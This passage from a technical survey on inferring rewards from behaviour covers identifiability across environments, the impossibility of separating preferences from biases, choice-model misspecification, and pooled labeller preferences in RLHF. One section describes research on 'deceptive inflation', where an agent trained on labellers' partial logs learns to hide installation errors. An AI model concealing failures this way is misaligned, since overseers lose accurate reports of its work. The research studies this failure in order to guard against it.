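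The error shows up when the dynamics change. Suppose a manufacturer introduces an engine that never wears out. Whether the owner keeps a good engine or replaces it, the next period now starts with a good engine, so only the present rewards affect the choice. The analyst predicts that the owner will replace good engines 10% of the time, but the owner actually replaces them 2% of the time.

Kang calls the anchor a normalisation that does not restrict which preferences the model can represent. This is true in a single environment, where some reward with a zero anchor fits any noisy policy. For forecasts under new dynamics, however, the anchor is a factual claim about how the reward for one action varies between states, and the original data are not enough to test it.

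### Observing the same agent in a second environment

Data from the engine that never wears out would also have revealed the mistake. Suppose the reward for replacing a good engine is still zero, and the reward for replacing a worn one is an unknown $d$. The first record allows any value of $d$, as long as the reward for keeping a good engine is $2.21 - 0.9d$. When the engine never wears out, that reward equals the log-odds of keeping a good engine. If the owner keeps it 98.2% of the time, the log-odds are about 4, so $d$ is about −2.

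In general, each environment has its own values and its own policy, but the reward is the same:

$$\log\pi_1(a\mid s) + V_1(s) - \gamma_1\mathbb{E}_1[V_1(s')] \;=\; \log\pi_2(a\mid s) + V_2(s) - \gamma_2\mathbb{E}_2[V_2(s')].$$

Each pair of state and action gives one such equation, and the unknowns are the two lists of values. One degree of freedom always remains, because adding a constant to every reward changes the values but not the choices. Cao and colleagues prove that if no other freedom remains, the two policies determine the reward up to that constant.

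Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this condition into one that a computer can check. With $n$ states, and $P_{i,a}$ for the table of transition probabilities under action $a$ in environment $i$, it is

$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix} I-\gamma_1P_{1,a_1} & I-\gamma_2P_{2,a_1}\\ \vdots & \vdots\\ I-\gamma_1P_{1,a_k} & I-\gamma_2P_{2,a_k}\end{pmatrix} = 2n-1 .$$

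The rank counts the independent equations. For the two engines it is 3, which is exactly what two states require.

Observing two agents that discount the future differently can also remove the ambiguity, even if the dynamics stay the same, provided that the actions make enough difference to what happens next. More precisely, a constant must be the only function of the state whose expected next value is the same under every action. For a noisy, discounted version of Kalman's one-variable problem, Cao and colleagues find that two discount rates are always enough, even though their reward includes the cross term that a single record could not determine.

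A deadline can provide similar variation. With one step left, an agent weighs only the immediate reward and a final payoff, while its earlier choices also reflect what comes later. Cao and colleagues extend a result by Kim and co-authors (2021) for agents whose reward does not change over time. The result applies when moves are deterministic, the agent can stay in its starting state, and every state is at most $d$ moves away. An analyst who knows the final payoff can then determine the reward up to a constant from how the policy changes over $d+1$ steps.

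Perfect agents must be observed in more environments, because their behavior in each one gives only inequalities that the reward must satisfy. If an experimenter can choose any dynamics, Amin and Singh show that a small, logarithmic number of experiments is enough to recover the reward up to zero point and scale. Binary search shows why so few can be enough. Suppose the best state's reward is 1 and the worst state's is 0, and the agent must choose between staying forever in a third state and a coin toss that leads forever to the best or the worst. If the agent takes the toss, the third state's reward is at most 0.5. Ten such choices, with the odds adjusted each time, narrow the third state's reward to an interval of about 0.001. Cao and colleagues credit Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) with a similar result for suitably chosen environments.

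Rolland and colleagues tested their condition on a grid of 100 cells where an agent could move in four directions. Moves went to a random neighbouring cell 40% of the time in one environment and 20% of the time in the other. The condition held, and the recovered reward matched the true one up to a constant. The demonstrators were computed policies that followed the assumed choice model exactly, so the experiment tested the mathematics but not whether people behave this way.

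### Where further environments do not help

Two environments can satisfy the condition and still be too similar to be useful. Suppose that in the second environment, a good engine has a 1% chance of staying good when the owner keeps it, instead of always wearing out. The true rewards and the falsely anchored rewards then predict choice frequencies that differ by at most about a quarter of a percentage point, so telling them apart would take well over 100,000 recorded decisions. Rolland and colleagues warn that small errors in estimated transition probabilities can change the rank, and give a stricter test that allows for them.

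The method can also fail when the analyst is wrong about how patient the experts are. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) studied a toy problem with two experts whose discount factors the analyst did not know. For every pair of discount factors tried, exactly one reward, up to a constant, explained both experts, so a unique answer is no evidence that the assumptions behind it are right. About 40% of these rewards transferred poorly to new tasks.

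Some ambiguity remains however many experts are observed. If the agent's actions don't affect part of the state, its choices provide no information about a reward that depends only on that part. Someone who enjoys sunny days behaves the same as someone indifferent to the weather. Rolland and colleagues prove this for any variable whose next value depends only on its previous value, even if the way it changes differs between environments.

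A reward that remains ambiguous may still be good enough for a particular use. Rolland and colleagues show that every reward that fits the observed experts gives the best policy in a new environment exactly when observing an expert there would rule out no further rewards. They tested this on a windy grid with 400 states in all. No number of experts identified the reward, and experts beyond the fourth did not narrow the set of possible rewards. A reward recovered from the first four gave the best policy under a wind pattern that none of them had faced.

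In a model of a firm's investment decisions, productivity changed regardless of what the firm did. The equations from two experts had a rank of 552, short of the 799 needed to identify the reward. Assuming that the reward was a weighted sum of three known quantities (sales, remaining capital and investment) made it fully identifiable. Like an anchor, this assumption adds knowledge about the reward rather than new behaviour, and it helps only if the list of quantities is right.

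These results also assume that rewards depend only on the current state and action. Skalse and colleagues show that the prospects for transfer are much worse if rewards can depend on the next state too. For example, rewards of 2 and 0 for two equally likely outcomes produce the same behaviour as rewards of 1 and 1, because both average 1. If the first outcome becomes 90% likely, the averages are 1.8 and 1. Their Theorem 4.2 shows that wherever the dynamics differ, a reward that fits the old environment can have any average in the new one.

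### Combining sources, or keeping every reward that fits

Different kinds of data can also complement each other. Skalse and colleagues call two sources *incomparable* if each distinguishes some rewards that the other does not. They prove (Theorem 4.1) that combining two such sources leaves strictly less ambiguity than using either alone, because a reward has to fit both. But they add that in a fixed environment most sources leave similar ambiguities, and they suggest using data from several environments.

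Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose a method for when the extra data are unavailable. They keep the whole feasible set $\mathcal{F}$ and choose the decision $x$ with the smallest worst-case loss over it:

$$x^* \in \arg\min_x \max_{r\in\mathcal{F}} L(r,x).$$

In one example, Alice assigns values of 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2 to passing a ball, a square and a triangle on a three-lane road. The task is to estimate how much more she values always steering right than always steering left. The true difference is 0.39. Six pieces of feedback, including one demonstration and several comparisons, leave a range of possible differences from −0.62 to 1.02. The robust estimate is the midpoint, 0.20, which can be wrong by at most 0.82. An estimate from an arbitrary reward consistent with the feedback could be wrong by as much as 1.64.

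The range includes zero, so the feedback does not establish which policy Alice prefers. The robust method reveals this ambiguity but cannot remove it, and Lazzati and Metelli accept that some problems need more feedback or weaker guarantees. The guarantee also requires the true reward to be in the feasible set, so it fails if the analyst has misunderstood how Alice's feedback relates to her preferences.

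### What the remedies become for language models

In a task with a single prompt and answer, the answer does not affect which prompt comes next, so there are no dynamics to vary. Comparisons between answers to the same prompt cannot determine a constant added to the reward of every answer to that prompt.

A developer could fix the zero point of each prompt's scores with an *anchor answer*. For example, a standard refusal could score 0 for every prompt, and labellers could compare other answers with it. The scores would then be unique for a known choice sharpness, but comparing them across prompts could be misleading. Suppose a refusal is really worth −3 when a user asks for a recipe and 2 when a user asks for help with a weapon. A recipe worth 1 then scores 4, while a safe, informative reply to the weapon request worth 2.5 scores 0.5, so the anchor reverses their order. This would not affect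 training with a penalty for departing from the reference model, but a company that used the scores to select the best answers from many prompts would choose the wrong one.

With ratings, the developer doesn't have to assume that the anchor is equally good for every prompt. Comparisons determine the differences in reward between answers to a prompt, and a rating of one answer can set the level. Neither source contains all the information in the other, so Theorem 4.1 applies. This helps explain why Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's small reward model chose better answers from a mixed pool when its training included each prompt's average rating. But a rating has to mean the same thing for every prompt, and the developer has to know how a point on the rating scale translates into reward. Payment judgements and response times may also provide information about scale.

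In tasks with several turns, answers affect what comes next, so a second environment becomes possible. Suppose an assistant can answer at once, for a reward of 1, or ask a clarifying question and then give a better answer. Without discounting, rewards of −1 for the question and 3 for the answer total 2, as do rewards of 1 and 1. Labellers who compare only complete conversations cannot distinguish these two sets of rewards, and the assistant should ask under both.

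Now suppose half the users leave when they see a question. Asking is worth $-1 + 0.5\times3 = 0.5$ under the first pair of rewards and $1 + 0.5\times1 = 1.5$ under the second, so the assistant should answer at once under the first pair and ask under the second. Comparisons that include abandoned conversations would distinguish the two pairs, because they show how labellers judge a question the user never answers.

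The theorems are harder to apply to language models than to engines. The rank test requires a table of transition probabilities, and developers do not have one that covers every reply a user might give. A user's age or native language also stays the same whatever the assistant writes, so a reward that depends only on such traits would remain unidentifiable however long the conversation.

### Whether a model's failures narrow the set

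*Learning from Failures* claims to reduce the ambiguity without any of these additions. Its method, *failure-aware inverse reinforcement learning*, tries to recover the reward behind a language model trained to avoid toxic text. For each prompt, it pairs an answer from the trained model with one from the original model and assumes the trained model's answer is better. The theory treats the reward as a weighted sum of features of the answer. A *failure* is a pair whose answers the current reward estimate ranks wrongly or scores almost equally. The method can also use toxicity labels to find failures.

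One version requires the better answer in every pair to have a reward higher by at least a margin $M$, with a larger margin for failures. Its Theorem 1 correctly states that this shrinks the set of allowed rewards, but multiplying a reward by a large enough number meets the stricter requirement without changing how it ranks any answers. Suppose the ordinary margin is 0.8 and the margin for failures is 1.6. A reward with a lead of 0.8 on a failed pair is excluded, but twice that reward is allowed. The larger margin therefore removes only a difference of scale, which Amin and Singh would call representational.

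The other version gives failures more weight in the training loss and shows that fewer rewards then stay below a fixed loss. Doubling the weight of every pair would also leave fewer rewards below that loss, without adding any information.

The experiments used models of at most 410 million parameters, with 20,000 pairs for each. A model retrained on the failure-aware reward produced toxic text about 6% of the time, compared with 9% for the standard method and 4% for the true reward. The improvement is useful, but better use of limited data could explain it even if the feasible set stays the same.

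The most direct evidence comes from Pythia-410M, a 2023 model, and is now mainly of historical interest. The table shows how far each recovered reward is from the true one after removing differences in zero point and scale.

| Method | Distance from the true reward (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Standard, margin version | 0.686 ± 0.002 |
| Standard, entropy version | 0.709 ± 0.003 |
| Failure-aware with labels, margin version | 0.669 ± 0.007 |
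| Failure-aware with labels, entropy version | 0.628 ± 0.016 |
| Failure-aware without labels, margin version | 0.850 ± 0.037 |
| Failure-aware without labels, entropy version | 0.822 ± 0.011 |

*Learning from Failures* states in its text that the version without toxicity labels has the smallest distance from the true reward, but its table shows the opposite. It also states that results vary less between runs, but the distances vary more for all four failure-aware methods. The versions without labels classified toxic text better than the standard methods, so a reward can improve at that task while moving further from the reward that produced the behaviour. Only the versions with toxicity labels came closer to the true reward, and those labels added information that the pairs did not contain.

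## The view that behaviour cannot separate wants from mistakes

The results so far all assumed a known choice model, but nobody knows the right one for people. Obermayer and Muckler faced this problem in 1965, when the goals they inferred for their operators depended on how the analysis treated reaction delays and a state variable that the operators might not have perceived. If an analyst has to infer both the choice model and the reward from the same behaviour, a great many combinations fit.

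### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward $R$ and a *planner* $p$, a function that takes a reward and returns a policy. The planner therefore contains all of the person's skill, biases and false beliefs. The observer sees only the resulting policy, $\pi = p(R)$. Armstrong and Mindermann make the observer's task as easy as possible by assuming that the observer already knows the whole policy and can predict every action.

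Suppose someone always takes the stairs and never the lift. At least four pairs explain this:

- The person likes the stairs and chooses rationally.
- The person hates the stairs and always chooses the worst option. If the first pair is $(p, R)$, this one is $(-p, -R)$, where the planner $-p$ does with any reward what $p$ would do with its negative.
- The person doesn't care, so the reward is zero everywhere. The planner returns "take the stairs" whatever the reward is.
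- The person gets a reward of 1 for doing whatever the policy prescribes and 0 for anything else, and chooses rationally. Like the cost $(u+Kx)^2$ for Kalman's controllers, this reward describes a habit.

"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" shows in its first theorem that every reward is compatible with every policy, given a suitable planner. The proof takes one line, because a planner may ignore the reward and return the observed policy.

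Amin and Singh's experiments cannot remove this ambiguity, because the pairs $(p,R)$ and $(-p,-R)$ predict the same action in every environment. The ambiguity could have serious consequences when a system acts on the person's behalf. Armstrong and Mindermann use a *no-free-lunch* result that Everitt and co-authors proved in 2017. The *regret* of a policy is how much less reward it earns than the best policy would. The result is that, if any reward is possible, every policy the system could adopt has at least half the largest possible regret under some reward.

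### Why simplicity does not pick out the true pair

When theories fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann test this idea by measuring the complexity of a pair as the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

A program for the true pair needs only a few more instructions to produce the policy, by running the planner on the reward. A few further instructions, such as "ignore the reward and follow this policy", turn the policy into the third or fourth pair above. These degenerate pairs are therefore at most slightly more complex than the true pair, and they are among the simplest that fit. The negative pair adds only two minus signs to the true pair, so it is about as complex.

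These claims depend on the programming language, since someone could design a language in which the true pair is a single symbol, but in any reasonable language the instructions involved are short. Counting the program's running time as well as its length does not help identify the true pair, and neither does limiting the complexity of the planner alone or the reward alone.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the true pair of planner and reward is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones, so a preference for simplicity would favour a wrong pair. A realistic planner has to specify how strong each bias is. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. They argue that one cannot tell from the policy alone how much of this is bias, and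 that people's judgements of what is rational vary between cultures and individuals.

This conjecture is the least secure step in the argument. If people do work out their actions from goals, the shortest description of their behaviour may include those goals, and the true pair would then be about as simple as the degenerate ones. Even so, a preference for simplicity would not pick out the true pair.

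### Normative assumptions

An observer therefore has to add *normative assumptions*, Armstrong and Mindermann's term for assumptions about the reward or the planner that the observer cannot get from observations alone. One example is that people usually pick the option they would be happier with. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people judge what others want and when they are mistaken all the time, and often agree. The theorem applies to human observers too, so people must share some such assumptions.

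Their poker example shows how much the inferred reward depends on such assumptions. Alice has a hand that only four tens can beat, and Bob is playing very confidently. She calls his bet. She may want the money and think Bob is unlikely to have four tens. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and infer from his confidence that he has them. The two rewards are exact opposites, but each explains the call when combined with the right belief. Reading the program in Alice's head might settle which reward she has, but only for someone who knew what its variables stood for.

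Mistaken perceptions cause the same problem when people learn from experience. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) proves that an agent that misperceives its rewards chooses with the same probabilities as one that perceives them correctly in some other environment. For example, if an option succeeds 80% of the time and someone overlooks a quarter of the successes, they learn about it exactly as an accurate observer would about an option that succeeds 60% of the time. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) starts from the premise that behaviour leaves an agent's beliefs about the world partly undetermined, and examines which actions remain possible given that uncertainty.

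### The longer answer

Suppose 80% of labellers prefer answer A to answer B, and A is longer. Standard training again infers a reward lead of 1.386 for A, but some or all of that lead might come from the labellers' liking for length. The table lists some explanations that fit the 80% exactly. The last column shows how often the trained model would give A if the developer knew the true lead, with $\beta = 0.5$ and a reference model that gives A and B equally often.

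| Explanation | A's true lead | What the labellers add | Trained model gives A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is better | 1.386 | Nothing | 94% |
| A is somewhat better, and labellers like length | 0.386 | 1.0 for the longer answer | 68% |
| The answers are equally good, and labellers like length | 0 | 1.386 for the longer answer | 50% |
| A is worse, and labellers like length a lot | −0.5 | 1.886 for the longer answer | 27% |
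| Labellers choose against their own values | −1.386 | They reverse the lead | 6% |

Unlike the prompt constants, these differences do not cancel in training.

More comparisons of the same kind would only establish the figure of 1.386 more precisely. Let $q$ be the quality of an answer and $h$ the extra appeal of its length. The labellers' log-odds are

$$\big[q(y_1) - q(y_2)\big] + \big[h(y_1) - h(y_2)\big],$$

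so an analyst can add any function of length to $q$, subtract it from $h$, and fit the data equally well. Comparing answers of equal length removes $h$, and shows which of two 200-word answers is better. It doesn't show whether a 200-word answer is better than a 100-word one.

A developer who adjusts the scores so that length no longer counts makes the normative assumption that length has no value of its own. This is reasonable for an answer padded with repetition, but an adjustment based only on word count would also penalise a recipe that is longer because it gives the oven temperature.

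### Which errors in the choice model are tolerable

If every choice model is somewhat wrong, it matters how wrong it can be before the inferred reward becomes useless. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) works this out for demonstrations, by analysing when the inferred reward is still equivalent to the true one even though the data come from a different choice model than the one the analyst assumed.

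How wrong the analyst's model of the demonstrator can be depends on what the analyst needs from the inferred reward. Someone who only wants the best policy can assume a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator even if the real one makes quite different errors. By their Theorem 3.1, the inferred reward has the right best policies as long as the demonstrator takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. If the reward must rank all policies correctly, the analyst can be wrong only about the choice sharpness $b$. An analyst who assumes a perfect demonstrator has no guarantee if that assumption is wrong in any way.

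The first result does not carry over completely to comparisons. Suppose labellers prefer A to B 51% of the time, A to C 51% of the time, and B to C 99% of the time. A beats each of the others more than half the time, so it is the best answer by the same standard. If each pair comes up equally often, a Bradley–Terry model ranks the answers by their total wins. With 100 comparisons per pair, A wins 102 and B wins 148, so the model ranks B first. This happens because a Bradley–Terry model cannot fit every set of comparisons. It cannot happen with demonstrations, since a Boltzmann-rational model can fit any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability.

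Labellers' preference for longer answers can also violate the condition. If the shorter answer is better by 0.5 but that preference adds 1.0 to the longer one's score, 62% of labellers choose the worse answer.

The analyst must also know the discount factor and the transition probabilities. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) proved that getting these approximately right does not guarantee that the inferred reward is approximately right. In 2022 they had written that it presumably would be. The 2024 paper measures the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank all policies the same way. However small the error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities, the distance can reach 0.5, at which point the rewards have almost nothing in common.

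With potential shaping, a tiny error in the discount factor can change which choice is best. In the earlier example of states A and B, a potential of 1,000 for B gives rewards of 900 for going there and −999 for leaving. At a discount factor of 0.9, the route through B is still worth 0.9. With the same rewards and a discount factor of 0.91, it is worth about −9.1, so finishing at once for 0.6 is better.

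Small errors in the observed behaviour can be just as damaging. A demonstrator with $b=1$ chooses A over B 50.25% of the time if A is better by 0.01, and 49.75% of the time if A is worse by 0.01. An error of half a percentage point in the recorded choice rate can therefore reverse the inferred preference. This result is less alarming than it sounds, because the distance measure ignores scale, so a mistake about someone who is nearly indifferent counts as much as one about someone who cares strongly.

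These are all worst cases, and Skalse and Abate note that restricting the possible rewards might avoid some of them. Language-model training on single answers has no discount factor and no next state, so those two errors cannot occur, although errors about how labellers choose still can.

### What people compare

A choice model also has to say what people are comparing. When labellers judge two *segments* of behaviour, such as two short clips of a car driving, standard methods assume that they compare the sum of the rewards in each. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people compare regret instead, meaning how far each segment falls short of the best possible behaviour. If actions have certain outcomes, the regret of a segment is

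$$V^*(\text{start}) - \big[\text{rewards in the segment} + V^*(\text{end})\big],$$

where $V^*$ is the value of a state under the best policy.

In one of their examples, the first driving segment shows a car speeding towards a brick wall but not yet hitting it, and the second shows a car escaping a crash with only a scrape. Suppose a crash has a reward of −50 and a scrape −5. The first segment has a total reward of 0 and the second has −5. The regret is 50 for the first, because the driver was safe at the start and can no longer avoid the crash. It is 0 for the second if the scrape was the best outcome still available. Most people would presumably prefer the second. An analyst who assumes that they compare total rewards would infer that they find scrapes rewarding.

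Knox and colleagues also prove that comparisons of sums can fail to determine the best policy, even with unlimited data. Suppose a robot receives a reward of -1 for every step until it reaches its goal. If labellers compare segments of equal length, adding 2 to the reward for each step changes none of their comparisons, but each step now gives a reward of 1, so the best policy is never to reach the goal. Skalse and colleagues' stronger result for pieces of trajectories avoided this problem because their labeller could compare pieces of different lengths. If labellers never make errors, comparisons of sums also fail to show whether a gamble is worth taking. Comparisons of single steps contain no information about the discount factor.

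Comparing segments by regret avoids these problems. The best possible segments are exactly those with zero regret, so they are preferred to every worse segment, and together they determine the best policies. This approach assumes that people recognise the best behaviour when they see it, which Knox and colleagues expect to be less true where people have less expertise.

Knox and colleagues tested both models on people. Subjects learned a delivery game on a grid, then compared pairs of short segments of play. In the game, reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep cost $50, and each move cost a small amount. Removing subjects who did badly on a comprehension test left 1,812 choices from 50 people. The average prediction loss was 0.62 for the model based on summed reward and 0.57 for the one based on regret, compared with 0.69 for guessing. With plenty of data, both models led to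 nearly optimal policies, but the regret model did so more often when there were few choices to learn from.

The experiment also contains a normative assumption. Knox and colleagues excluded anyone who preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting one, reasoning that such people must have misunderstood the task or not paid attention. That was probably right, but the choices are equally consistent with wanting to hit sheep.

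For language models, the difference between the regret model and the sum model matters mainly when labellers judge parts of a task. The two models make the same predictions when labellers compare complete answers to the same prompt and nothing follows those answers.

### Labellers who see only part of what happened

A labeller who judges an AI agent's work may see only a log or a summary. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) assumes that such a labeller forms a belief about what happened and compares expected rewards under that belief, with Bradley–Terry errors.

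In their main example, an agent installs a graphics driver, worth 1, and can then try to install a second program, CUDA. Success is worth another 10 and failure is worth −5. The agent can also switch off error messages during the installation. If it then fails, the log looks as if the agent had stopped after the driver, and the labeller values this concealment at another −1. Suppose the installation works half the time, and a labeller who sees only the driver in the log thinks there is a 50% chance that the agent hid a failure.

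| Plan | True value | Value as judged from the log |
|---|---|---|
| Stop after the driver | 1 | −2 |
| Install CUDA and show errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Install CUDA and hide errors | 3 | 4.5 |

A hidden failure is worth −5 in total and a visible one −4, but the labeller values the hidden failure's log at −2 because the agent may have just stopped. Training on these judgements therefore favours hiding errors. Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*, because the agent's behaviour leads the labeller to overrate it. With these rewards, training favours showing errors only if the labeller suspects concealment more than 83% of the time.

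A labeller's suspicion can also make training favour the wrong plan. If the installation works only 10% of the time and the labeller is 90% sure that a missing message means a hidden failure, the best plan is to stop after the driver. But training favours a visible attempt, which loses 2.5 on average, because the labeller mistakes stopping for a hidden failure.

A developer who knew exactly what labellers believed could correct for those beliefs, but some ambiguity would remain. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent switched off the error messages. If the labeller considers both equally likely, the comparisons determine only the average reward of the two kinds of success. A reward of 10 for both kinds fits the comparisons, but so does a reward of 0 for a success with errors shown and 20 for one with errors hidden. Under the second pair, hiding errors is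 worth 8 and showing them −1.5, so a developer who happened to infer these rewards would train the agent to hide its errors. Comparing more of these logs would not reveal the mistake.

This ambiguity depends on the task. In another example, where an agent installs Python and then NumPy, a correct model of the labeller's beliefs determines the total reward of every course of action up to a constant. Lang and colleagues tried the correction in four cases with simulated labellers, and it led to the best policy in three. They attribute one of these successes to luck, because the comparisons had not ruled out rewards that favour other policies. They also prove that without this ambiguity, a small error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred values. This is much better than Skalse and Abate's results for discount factors, but a developer still needs a good estimate of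 what each labeller believes about things missing from the log.

### How far the replies go

One reply to Armstrong and Mindermann is that mild assumptions about people are enough, since nobody seriously thinks that labellers choose against their own values. They partly agree, and hope that a few minimal assumptions and enough data will determine the rest. The delivery game also provides evidence for such assumptions. Its subjects had learned what each outcome was worth, and both choice models predicted their choices better than guessing did, which would not happen if people chose at random or against their own values.

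If we assume that the better answer usually wins, the last row of the table becomes implausible for the longer answer. This assumption does not establish whether the true lead is 1.386 or 0.386, and it allows the longer answer to be worse in some pairs. Mild assumptions therefore rule out absurd explanations but not ordinary biases.

A developer can learn more by testing the choice model independently. They could show labellers pairs of answers that say the same thing, with one longer only because it repeats itself. If labellers choose the longer one 73% of the time, their liking for length is worth about 1.0, and subtracting this from 1.386 leaves a true lead of 0.386. The developer has to assume that repetition is worthless and that labellers like length just as much when the answers differ in substance. Such tests work best where someone already knows the right choice, as in the delivery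 game, but nobody knows it for the questions where developers most need labellers.

A known bias can help an analyst infer what someone wants. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of a person near a hole with one reward above and another below. A rational person keeps away from the hole whatever the rewards are, so the choice reveals nothing about them. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, which reveals which one is larger. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) reports that earlier attempts to learn how people decide often worked better when they built in known biases. It also warns against giving less weight to every judgement made in a situation that invites bias, because some labellers avoid the bias and give useful answers.

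Labellers can also follow instructions and explain themselves. Instructions give the developer a standard for identifying errors. If a developer tells labellers to ignore length and they still favour padded answers, the developer can call this an error without knowing what the labellers want. That is enough when the aim is a model that follows the developer's guidelines, but it gives little evidence about whether the guidelines match what users want.

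Stated reasons are harder to interpret, because giving a reason is also behaviour, and an analyst has to assume that people know their reasons and report them honestly. Armstrong and Mindermann cite studies in which people's accounts of their own values changed with the order of the questions, and in which some people changed their minds about what was rational after hearing an argument. Suppose labellers choose the longer answer 80% of the time, but only 60% of the time after someone points out the padding. The longer answer's implied lead falls from 1.386 to about 0.4. Most developers would trust the second figure, because the labellers knew more by then, but the reminder may also have made them think they were supposed to prefer the shorter answer.

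## The view that there may be no single reward to recover

Asking how people's mistakes hide their reward assumes that they have one. Kalman found that some stable control laws are not optimal for any cost of the kind he considered. Similarly, some sets of comparisons do not fit any single reward. This can happen because labellers disagree with one another, or because one person has no settled ranking.

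### Comparisons that no scores explain

The three labellers whose majority choices ran in a circle prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each two times out of three. No scores can match these log-odds, because the differences between scores cancel around the cycle:

$$(r_A - r_B) + (r_B - r_C) + (r_C - r_A) = 0 .$$

The labellers' log-odds are $\ln 2$ for each comparison, so they add up to $3\ln 2$, or about 2.08.

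Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, give the exact condition for a fit. For each prompt, every answer $y$ must have a positive number $h(y)$ such that

$$\frac{P(y \text{ beats } y')}{P(y' \text{ beats } y)} = \frac{h(y)}{h(y')}$$

for every pair in the data. The reward is then $\log h(y)$. Around any cycle of answers the ratios on the right multiply to 1, while those of the three answers above multiply to 8.

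A developer can make sure the condition holds by drawing the winning answers from one source and the losing answers independently from another. Suppose a strong language model writes answer A 60% of the time and answer B 30%, while a weak one writes A 20% of the time and B 30%, and the developer always labels the strong model's answer as the winner. A then beats B in $0.6 \times 0.3 = 18\%$ of all pairs and loses to it in $0.3 \times 0.2 = 6\%$, so its odds of beating B are 3 to 1. Pukdee and colleagues prove that a Bradley–Terry reward always fits such data. An answer's reward is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the winning source to its probability under the losing source (here $\ln 3$ for A and 0 for B). A perfect fit to a synthetic dataset may therefore only reflect how the developer built the dataset.

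Pooling can also cause the other kind of failure, where the order of the answers is clear but the odds do not multiply along the chain, even if no labeller contradicts another. Suppose half the labellers value A at 8, B at 4 and C at 0, and the other half are indifferent. As a group, they prefer A to B 74% of the time, and B to C equally often. A Bradley–Terry model that matched those rates would have them choose A over C 89% of the time, but they do so only 75% of the time. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves that a single Bradley–Terry model cannot in general represent a mixture of such models.

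### What training returns when nothing fits

Training still produces scores. Pukdee and colleagues show that it finds the Bradley–Terry model whose predicted choice probabilities are closest to the real ones. Closeness means the Kullback–Leibler divergence, averaged over pairs in proportion to how often each appears in the data.

Training scores the three answers in the cycle equally only if all three pairs are equally common. If A–B and B–C each make up 45% of the comparisons and C–A only 10%, the best fit scores A 0.37 above B and B 0.37 above C. It predicts that A beats C 68% of the time, although A actually wins 33%. If the rare pair is A–B instead, the order becomes B, C, A, and if it is B–C, the order becomes C, A, B. The developer can therefore make any of the three answers come first by choosing how often to show each pair, and collecting more labels in the same proportions won't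 change the result.

Training then magnifies the difference. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a reference model that gives all three answers equally often, training on the first set of scores makes A about 1,500 times as likely as C, even though most labellers prefer C to A.

### Pooling labellers who disagree

Most preference datasets combine many people's labels without giving the reward model any information about who gave which. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects the labels but is missing from the reward model's input. They prove that if the developer samples all pairs equally often and has unlimited data, the learned scores rank answers by *Borda count*. An answer's Borda count is its average chance of beating another answer, which corresponds to a voting rule that gives candidates a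 point for each rival ranked below them.

The proof uses the fact that, at the minimum of the training loss, each answer's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. Of two answers, the one with the higher score has a better predicted chance against every opponent they share, and a better than even predicted chance against the other. It therefore has more predicted wins, and so more actual wins.

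A majority with weak preferences can therefore outvote a minority with strong ones. Suppose A is worth 4 more than B to 30% of labellers and 1 less than B to the other 70%. Averaged over all labellers, the gain from choosing A is $0.3 \times 4 - 0.7 \times 1 = +0.5$. With Bradley–Terry errors, the first group chooses A 98.2% of the time and the second 26.9%, so A wins 48.3% of the pooled comparisons, and the reward model scores B higher by 0.07. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a reference model that gives A and B equally often, the trained model gives A 33% of the time. If the reward were the mean gain, the trained model would give A 99% of the time.

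Raising the minority's gain from 4 to 400 would barely change this. A would still lose, winning 48.8% of comparisons, even though the mean gain would be about 119. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the danger with a hypothetical chatbot for college applicants. Most of its customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Training on customers' comparisons teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less, which slightly helps most customers and badly hurts the few who need the money. *The Sign Estimator* similarly finds that standard training gives weak preferences too much influence and strong ones too little.

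The mean may not be the right target. Computing it requires one unit of reward to be equivalent for everyone. Siththaranjan and colleagues also point out that serving whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

A better algorithm could not recover the mean from the same labels. If every labeller preferred B by 0.07, A would also win 48.3% of comparisons, so this population cannot be told apart from the divided one, where the mean favours A, using the data alone. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that every method based on anonymous comparisons gets the mean ranking wrong for some population. They also show that standard training gets the ranking right if people's departures from the mean vary independently and in the same way for every answer. Personal taste that adds similar random variation to every answer therefore does little harm. The Pell Grant breaks the condition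 because opinions about it vary much more than opinions about other advice.

The Borda count also depends on which other answers the developer includes. Shirali and colleagues give an example with two equally large groups:

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group's reward | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Second group's reward | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Mean | 4.5 | 5 | 4 |

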